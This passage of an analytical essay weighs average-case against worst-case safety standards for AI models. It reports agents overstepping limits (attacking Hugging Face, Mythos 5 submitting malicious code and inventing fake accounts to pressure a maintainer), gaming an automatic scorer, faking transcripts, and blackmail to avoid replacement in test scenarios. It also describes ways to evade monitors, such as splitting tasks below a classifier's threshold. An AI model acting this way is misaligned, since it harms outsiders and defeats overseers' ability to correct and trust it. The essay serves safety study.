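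Scoring the whole conversation catches a failure that checking only the final reply would miss. In one child-safety test, a user presented a request about abusers' tactics as research, and Opus 5 accepted the framing and supplied more detail than it should have. It refused when later messages made the bad intent clearer, but the user already had the earlier answer.

A firm can't assume that a new model resists gradual escalation as well as its predecessor on every subject. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, did better than Opus 5 in conversations about biological weapons but worse in those about surveillance and influence operations. Anthropic introduced a test of influence operations for Fable 5.1, with sixteen scenarios and ten conversations in each. The simulated users reveal their deceptive intent gradually, often through ordinary-looking tasks like debugging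 code or editing copy, and partial help counts as a failure.

### When the model slips

In August 2025, after reports of people using ChatGPT during acute crises, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training might degrade as a conversation grew. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentioned suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that went against its safeguards. OpenAI did not say how often this happened.

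*The Assistant Axis*, published in January 2026 by researchers in programmes that include Anthropic's fellowship, examined what happens inside a model when it drifts from its usual persona. The researchers had each of three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 characters, such as an editor, a ghost and a jester, and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They then subtracted the average activations for these characters from the average for the model's usual helpful persona, the Assistant. The result defines a direction, the Assistant Axis, and a model's position along it shows how closely it is keeping to its usual persona.

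To test whether ordinary conversation moves a model along the axis, researchers had another model play the user in 100 conversations of each of four kinds, each up to 15 turns long. The models stayed close to the Assistant in coding and writing conversations, but drifted away when the user worked through emotional problems or pressed the model about its own nature. This happened with all three models tested, whichever of three models played the user.

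The researchers then tested whether models give more harmful answers when they are further from the Assistant. They put a model into a role in the first turn, asked it an unrelated question, and followed with a harmful request. They used 2,750 different openings and tested 440 harmful requests after each. The correlation between a model's position after the first turn and its rate of harmful answers was moderate, between 0.39 and 0.52. Models very rarely answered harmfully when they were close to the Assistant. Further away, the rate depended on the role. Models playing an angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

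Anthropic's summary of the research includes two longer simulated conversations that resemble the tenant's. In one, Qwen moved from sensible hedging to encouraging a user's growing belief that they were awakening the AI's consciousness. In the other, Llama gradually began acting as a romantic companion to a distressed user and then supported the user's thoughts of self-harm. Both simulated users were vulnerable, and neither was attacking the model. These are two selected examples, so they show that a model can drift this way but not how often it does.

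One result complicates OpenAI's explanation that safeguards wear down over long conversations. A user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis in its next reply, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous position. This suggests that the model's position depends more on what the user has just written than on where the model was before. Long conversations may therefore be risky mainly because they reach kinds of message that short ones seldom reach. However, the experiment stopped at 15 turns and OpenAI was describing much longer exchanges, so safeguards could still wear down somewhat. Either way, a monitor should examine what people write as well as count their turns.

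The researchers also tried to keep the models from drifting with a method they call activation capping. At several layers, software measures how far the activations lie along the axis and raises them to a set value only if they fall below it. On 1,100 jailbreak prompts that asked for a harmful persona, capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60%, and it did not lower scores on tests of general ability. It also prevented the bad replies when the researchers reran the two simulated conversations.

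Capping is useful against slips but too weak against attackers. Without it, the persona jailbreaks succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time, depending on the model. Cutting the lowest rate by 60% would still leave 26%. Capping also requires access to the model's internals, which a firm doesn't have if it rents the model from a developer.

OpenAI has reported large improvements since its 2025 statement, but none of its figures gives a value for H. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a 65% to 80% reduction in responses that fell short of its standards, following work with more than 170 mental health experts. At about the same time, The Decoder reported OpenAI's claim that the updated model was over 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026)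 reported a further 50% improvement in safe responses for long conversations involving suicide or self-harm. A rate of 95% can't rise by half, so presumably the newer tests were harder or the percentages measure different things. A 50% rise could mean going from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%, and a firm would treat those differently.

### Starting with one standard and switching to another

If most conversations are harmless and a few drift into misuse, a firm could start each one under an average-case standard and tighten the rules when signs of misuse appear. Ordinary users would then get a helpful model with few interruptions, and the strict filters would affect only the conversations that seemed to need them.

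OpenAI's May 2026 update takes roughly this approach to suicide, self-harm and harm to others. It trained ChatGPT to use warning signs from earlier in a conversation when interpreting a later request. A separate model also writes short factual notes about earlier signs of serious risk, called safety summaries, which ChatGPT can use in later conversations for a limited time. Carrying these notes between conversations matters in the tenant's case, because the tenant might describe the landlord's family on Monday and ask for an anonymous letter on Thursday.

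Drifting conversations are rare, so most of a monitor's alarms can be false. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 drifts into misuse, and a monitor catches 90% of those but also wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In 100,000 conversations, it would correctly flag 90 of the 100 that drift and wrongly flag 999 of the other 99,900. Only about 8% of its 1,089 alarms would be correct. For half to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.09%.

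False alarms, like failures, accumulate over turns. If the 1% applied to each message instead of each conversation, a harmless 50-turn conversation would have a 39% chance of setting off at least one alarm. Keeping that chance at 1% would require a false-alarm rate of only about 0.02% per message. So anyone who quotes a monitor's false-alarm rate should state whether it is per message or per conversation. Otherwise the users who talk to the model longest, who may include the loneliest, will get most of the false alarms.

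A monitor's speed matters too. Suppose that in the 50-turn conversation whose risk rises to 1% per turn after the twentieth, the stricter rules bring the risk back down to 0.01% per turn. A monitor that catches 90% of these conversations, but needs five risky turns to do so, cuts the failure rate from 26% to about 7%. Catching 99% with the same delay would cut it to 5.5%, and catching 90% with no delay would cut it to about 3%. In this example, reacting sooner helps more than missing fewer cases, but a monitor that reacts to the first faint sign will usually raise more false alarms.

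### What to do when the alarm sounds

With 11 false alarms for every correct one, the response matters as much as the monitor. The firm could refuse to continue, which would probably prevent the harm in the 90 drifting conversations but would also cut off 999 people who had done nothing wrong. Or it could use one of the milder responses OpenAI lists, such as calming the conversation down, leaving out harmful details or pointing to safer alternatives. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2025) also announced that the company would route sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. An innocent user might barely notice such a change.

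Suppose a refusal prevents all the harm in a conversation that the monitor catches, while a mild response prevents half of it and burdens an innocent user a tenth as much. If one unit of harm equals the harm of one wrongful refusal, the mild response is better than doing nothing when a drifting conversation would do more than about 2 units of harm. Refusal is better than doing nothing above about 11 units, but better than the mild response only above about 20. Between 2 and 20 units, the firm should respond mildly, even though refusal would prevent more harm.

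The choice also depends on the kind of drift. Refusing to write a threat is clearly right whether the tenant planned it or lost their temper. If the alarm concerns a user in distress and a model whose behaviour has begun to slip, ending the conversation could leave the person worse off, and correcting the model's behaviour is the better remedy. OpenAI made a similar distinction in its 2025 statement. It sent conversations in which users were planning to harm others to human reviewers, who could ban accounts and refer imminent threats to the police. It did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

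Published results suggest that a mild response can have very little effect on ordinary users. When OpenAI tested its safety summaries on everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between answers written with and without them. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy across more than 4,000 evaluations. The lower accuracy score is a reason for caution, because an inaccurate note about someone's state of mind could affect several later conversations.

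Firms that block requests outright come under pressure to loosen their rules. In August 2026, Anthropic cut Claude Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Those blocks depended on the subject, not on whether the conversation had drifted. But a switching rule that refuses whenever the monitor raises an alarm would annoy users in the same way, and the firm might raise the alarm threshold until the monitor missed much of the drift it was meant to catch.

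### Staying below the alarm

A hostile user can read about the monitor, or learn its limits by trial and error, and then stay just below the level that triggers it. The 90% detection rate is an average over conversations that drift in the usual ways, while an attacker can choose from the 10% that the monitor misses. If one of those paths gets a harmful answer 20% of the time, an attacker who repeats it in ten independent conversations has an 89% chance of getting at least one, and the firm's statistics on drifting users would barely change.

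The objection is correct about any switching rule that has passed only an average-case test. Until the monitor raises an alarm, a hostile user faces the lenient settings, so the strict ones offer no protection. The firm therefore has to apply the worst-case standard to the lenient settings, the monitor and the strict settings together. This means limiting the highest probability of harm that any adversary's strategy could achieve, whether or not the monitor has raised an alarm.

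Anthropic's tests of its cybersecurity safeguards come close to this. An attacking model gets 400 calls to the protected model, is told when the safeguards block it, and can rewind the conversation to try another path. Rewinding lets the attacker erase whatever raised suspicion, much as a real user can edit an old message or start a new chat. Attacks on Opus 5 had a very low success rate, similar to Fable 5's, and Fable 5.1 did about as well on a revised version of the test. Gray Swan's automated attacker also tried to extract useful information from Fable 5.1 through conversation on 200 harmful or dual-use questions, and succeeded on only two, both dual-use.

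Human testers found a way to avoid triggering the safeguards. Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired, made more than 6,500 requests over about 74 hours, trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce attacks on publicly documented software flaws. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the objective, so in ten sessions the testers split the task into requests that Anthropic allows, such as fixes, explanations of a type of flaw and small utilities, and never revealed the target or the overall aim to the model. No single request showed signs of misuse, so a monitor could have classified each one correctly without raising an alarm.

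Six of those ten sessions produced no working attack, and the other four succeeded only because a second, less capable model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could achieve comparable results on their own. That makes the leak unimportant for these tasks, which involved known flaws, including Log4Shell from 2021. That expectation is less reassuring for unpublished flaws, where a stronger model's harmless-looking pieces might be the parts an attacker couldn't get elsewhere.

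Linking conversations would help against users who split a task across several chats under one account. OpenAI's safety summaries do this only for self-harm and harm to others, though OpenAI may try similar methods in biology and cybersecurity. An attacker can still open a second account or take the pieces to another company's model, where no monitor can connect them. The firm therefore has to decide what its lenient settings may give to someone who never triggers the monitor, and test that limit with attackers who know how the monitor works. If they succeed too often, the firm has to apply the strict settings from the first message to whatever they obtained, though the monitor may still be worth keeping for the angry tenant and the slipping model.

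## When the size of the harm or the model's own conduct should decide instead

A patient hostile user might get a chatbot to write a threatening letter, or only to insult them. Under the test, both cases call for a worst-case standard because an adversary wrote the context. But the letter could terrify a family, while the insult reaches only the person who worked to get it, and the test doesn't factor in how bad a failure would be. It also relies on failures coming from what somebody put in the context, yet in 2026 agents from several developers did serious unauthorised things that no outsider had tried to make them do.

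### When no single failure matters much

In *Low stakes alignment* (2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of a model's decisions, and care only about its average behaviour over a period much longer than the developer needs to collect new data and retrain it. The developer can then train on the decisions that come up, without anticipating the tricky ones. If the inputs change, the model may do badly for a while, but retraining corrects it, and the mistakes made in the meantime do very little harm in total.

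Christiano also states this mathematically. Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost, T the total number of decisions, and k the delay, counted in decisions, before the developer can retrain the model on what has happened. The goal is to keep the model's total shortfall, compared with a model that behaves as it should, within a constant multiple of

ρ × k × √T

The shortfall per decision is then at most a multiple of ρk/√T, which shrinks as the model is used for longer. Here ρk is roughly the damage the model can do before anyone can correct it. If an insult costs a firm a penny and the firm can correct its chatbot after 10,000 replies, ρk is £100. With the same delay, if one reply could cost £10 million, ρk is £100 billion, which is too large for the guarantee to be worth anything.

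This argument holds no matter who wrote the inputs. Christiano compares the goal to standard results in online learning, the study of programs that keep learning as data arrive. Those results hold even when an opponent picks the data, but they assume a well-behaved training problem, which neural networks don't provide. For language models, Christiano therefore offers a heuristic argument and no proof. The firm with the rude chatbot doesn't need a proof. If it can lose only £100 before the next correction, it has no reason to pay for a search for the cleverest way to make the chatbot swear.

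This reasoning holds only under two conditions. First, AI systems must not be able to corrupt their own training quickly or seize resources from people, because if they could, nobody would be able to correct them in time. Second, people must be able to recognise the failures. Christiano warns that a situation can deteriorate in a thousand tiny pieces, none of which humans understand. For example, a summariser that slightly flattered one department in every report would never make a serious mistake, and its measured failure rate would be low because nobody had counted the flattery as a failure.

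### Control and severity together

Under the severity view, a firm chooses the standard by how much harm a failure could do and whether the firm could correct it. An average-case standard is enough if every failure is small and correctable, whoever the users are. If one failure could be irreversible, the firm needs a worst-case standard, even if all its users are honest. The table compares this rule with the test of who controls the model's context.

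| | Small harm that the firm can correct | Grave or irreversible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Only the developer and ordinary users write the context | A summariser puts last month's sales figure in this month's summary. Both rules: average case | A hospital's assistant gives one of its own nurses a fatal dose for a patient. Test: average case. Severity view: worst case |
| An adversary writes part of the context | Someone tricks a chatbot into insulting them. Test: worst case. Severity view: average case | A forged email gets an agent to empty a company's bank account. Both rules: worst case |

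The severity view is right about the insult. The person insulted chose the outcome, and filters strict enough to prevent it would interrupt many people who never wanted it. But this holds only if the harm stays small when other people copy the trick, and if it falls on whoever performed it. If a stranger's web page could make a shopping agent insult every customer who asked about dishwashers, it would harm people who had done nothing to cause it, and the shop might lose them all before it found the page.

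The hospital is a harder case. If the assistant calculates 50,000 doses a year and the hospital will accept one fatal error in a thousand years, the failure rate can be at most one in 50 million. By the rule of three, being 95% sure of that would take 150 million samples without a fatal error, which is 3,000 years of the hospital's doses. The average failure rate is still the right quantity to use, because the expected number of deaths depends on it, but the hospital could not collect enough samples to show that it was low enough.

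A limit on the largest h would solve this, because a mean can't exceed the maximum. But the worst-case standard takes its maximum over contexts that an adversary can produce, and the hospital has no adversary. Searching all possible text would mostly find nonsense strings that no nurse will type, which is how a worst-case search can favour the worse of two summarisers. The severity view therefore needs a different set of contexts, the rare ones that could really occur on a ward. For example, a nurse might type milligrams for micrograms, a patient's record might give two different weights, or the laboratory system might return yesterday's results. A tester can write such cases instead of waiting for them to turn up in a sample. Carlini and colleagues also thought such a search worthwhile where nobody is attacking.

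It is often easier to make the failure less severe. If the infusion pump refuses any dose above a limit set by the pharmacist, most errors that would have been fatal lead to an alarm and a phone call instead. This moves the assistant towards the left-hand column of the table, where sampling works.

Severity can't decide alone either, because people can imagine almost any general-purpose model causing grave harm. When the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over a bypass Amazon had reported, Fortune (2026) quoted Anthropic's reply that the same standard, applied across the industry, would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic had a commercial interest in saying so, but if one successful bypass in a dangerous subject were enough to withdraw a model, it's hard to see which model would stay on sale. Only the harm a model adds beyond what people can already do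 should count, and by Anthropic's account there was none in this case.

### Harm without a hostile author

The test focuses on hostile people, as developers long did. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) note in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that Anthropic's policy on catastrophic risks had so far come into force mainly because of human misuse. They put the risk that a model's own misaligned actions would contribute to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". In the artificial scenarios of Anthropic's earlier *Agentic misalignment*, models from every developer sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets when they had no other way to reach their goals or avoid replacement. At the time, Anthropic had not seen such behavior in real use.

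In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a known flaw in a piece of software. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark. The main motive for the attack seems to have been to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

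Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reported that agents often recognised that the attack was unrelated to their assignment, but most kept going. Only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, and none did. One reasoned that the attack was outside the intended scope but concluded, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

A defender of the test could point to the word "peers". Once the agents were writing to each other, each one's context was full of text that urged it towards misconduct, so other agents had taken the adversary's place. On that reading, the test requires a worst-case standard for any agent that other agents can write to. That extension is sensible, but it doesn't explain the conduct of the agent that set up the main board, because nobody had recruited that agent. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents'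 behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), it had concluded that its task had no legitimate solution. METR's more detailed counts are uncertain because its team relied on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read most of the transcripts, but the main events are not in doubt.

Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, had agents attempt two cybersecurity challenges with live internet access. AISI's incident report, which Willison quotes, counts 19 instances of unsanctioned action in 122 attempts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such action in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an unrelated open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and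 AISI knows of no harm to anyone. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes AISI as saying that it had never before seen such severe deception, "unprompted", against a real person. The usual cyber safeguards were off, so the model differed somewhat from the one an ordinary customer would have had.

AISI then examined how much the attack depended on the model's context. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, restarted the task in a simulation from just before the attack. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model was using to add as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. After about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when they let it continue the task, it attacked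 in every run they observed, even with all 16 edits.

This is the best evidence for the conduct view, because the researchers changed the context in ways that should have lowered h, and h hardly changed. Context still matters, though. When they added a section telling the model not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. That is a large improvement, but 12% is a terrible rate for disobeying a plain prohibition.

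To find out whether other models behave this way, Järviniemi and colleagues wrote 100 simulated challenges and recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Developer | Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
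| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

These figures are less reliable than they look. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra reasoned that its tool results were fabricated, so it might act differently on the real internet. Anthropic's later models suspected that their alignment was being tested far more often than Mythos 5 did, so AISI can't tell whether they had improved or had only recognised the test. GPT-5.5 never attacked, but its main reason for holding back was practical obstacles, so it might have attacked an easier target.

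The incidents in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) were milder. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on what it could fetch. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the effects minimal, and most of these cases probably belong in the left-hand column of the table. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reported a case that fits there less comfortably, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide.

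Some incidents support the conduct view less well. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained access to outsiders' systems during tests. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. The false instructions contributed to these failures, but the people who wrote them had made an honest mistake, so the test would have put these cases under the more lenient standard.

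### Whether to treat the model as an adversary

If a model can cause harm that nobody asked for, a firm might treat the model itself as the adversary. In its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic assesses the threat that a model with powerful access inside an organisation uses it to tamper with systems or decisions there, for example by altering the results of safety research. A model with aims of its own could behave well on the tasks a tester is likely to sample and badly on the few that served those aims. Because the model would choose when to fail, much as an outside attacker chooses the contexts, its average performance would be a poor guide to the harm it could do. Even the summariser, whose reports nobody has tampered with, would then need a worst-case standard.

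The 2026 incidents are only weak evidence that models have such aims. Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 was engaging in motivated reasoning, and that its motive was probably to complete its task. For instance, it often concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though plenty of human programmers use such assistants. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found favored letting the model continue. Greenblatt likewise reports that the OpenAI agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. They were trying to pass a test, with an alarming disregard for everyone else.

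Knowing whether the model was cutting corners to finish its work or pursuing a hidden aim would not have helped the maintainer, but it matters to a tester. Models that cut corners do so most when the work is hard or impossible, and a tester can set tasks like that. A model with a hidden aim might never show it under test.

The usual reply to the adversary proposal is that sampled behaviour is still the best evidence of a model's habits, and the AISI experiments support this reply. When asked about the attack, Mythos 5 gave the right answer, but it then carried out the attack. A firm that relied on the model's statements would have learned much less than one that observed its behaviour.

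The sample has to match the planned deployment, though. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found only the four incidents of that severity, or about one in 120 million. In AISI's challenges, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in about one run in five. The two rates are compatible because most of the 481 million transcripts gave the model no opportunity to break into anything. A firm that plans to give an agent long, difficult jobs with internet access needs the average over jobs like those, just as a counselling service needs the average over long conversations.

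A bad test result also deserves more weight than a good one. Models increasingly recognise tests, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to real use. Bad behaviour is harder to dismiss, and Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating it as important evidence even when the model reasons that its surroundings are simulated.

The strongest objection to relying on samples comes from METR's findings. The OpenAI agents did extensive research into faking or deleting parts of their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained some faked tool output. All the fakes METR saw were small trials, and Greenblatt saw no case in which agents altered the original record. But the tester's sample consists of transcripts, so if agents could rewrite them, the tester would be estimating the failure rate from evidence the model had edited. The first of Christiano's conditions,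 that AI systems can't corrupt the process that corrects them, would then fail too.

So a firm has reason to treat the model as an adversary when designing safeguards, even if it still judges the model by its sampled behaviour. The invoice firm's rule against paying unregistered accounts, for example, holds whatever made the model try to break it. Some defences against prompt injection don't protect against the model itself. CaMeL relies on the planning model to write an honest program, so it wouldn't stop that model from adding a step that forwards the clerk's messages. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) likewise states that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

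### What the law expects a provider to foresee

European law divides these cases by what a provider could have expected. The EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions of use, as described in the instructions, sales materials and technical documents. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is use outside that purpose that a provider could expect, given how people behave and how the product might interact with other systems, AI systems among them. The provider of a high-risk system must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and take measures against them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* later postponed the dates for high-risk systems, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*.

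The definition of misuse does not require hostility. Suppose the hospital bought its assistant for adult patients, and one night a nurse uses it for a child because nothing else is available. Under the test she is an ordinary user, and an average over past doses would include no children. Under the Act the provider has to consider her case, because tired people can be expected to use the wrong tool when it is the only one they have. Foreseeability therefore provides a way to decide which rare contexts to examine when there is no adversary, which the severity view lacked.

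It also means the provider doesn't have to work out whether a tenant who ends up asking a chatbot for a threatening letter planned the request or lost their temper, because both are foreseeable.

But foreseeability determines only which failures a provider must consider, not how rare they must be. The Act sets strictness mainly by severity, in four tiers from prohibited uses to minimal-risk ones. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes also adjusting individual requirements, such as human oversight and cybersecurity, to how severe and how uncertain each risk is. Foreseeability also gives less protection than the context-control test against new kinds of attack. Any provider can foresee that people will attack its product, but it may argue that nobody could have foreseen the particular method, whereas a worst-case standard obliges it to look for unpublished methods.

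The definition fits a model's own misconduct awkwardly, because misuse is a kind of use and nobody used Mythos 5 to attack the maintainer. The wording about interaction with other AI systems fits the OpenAI agents better, since they drew each other in. The broader duty to deal with foreseeable risks doesn't depend on anybody's use, and what counts as foreseeable changes as incidents become public. In 2025 a provider could have argued that nobody would expect an agent to invent several people to win over a code reviewer, but a provider whose agent did so now would have to explain why it had ignored AISI's report.
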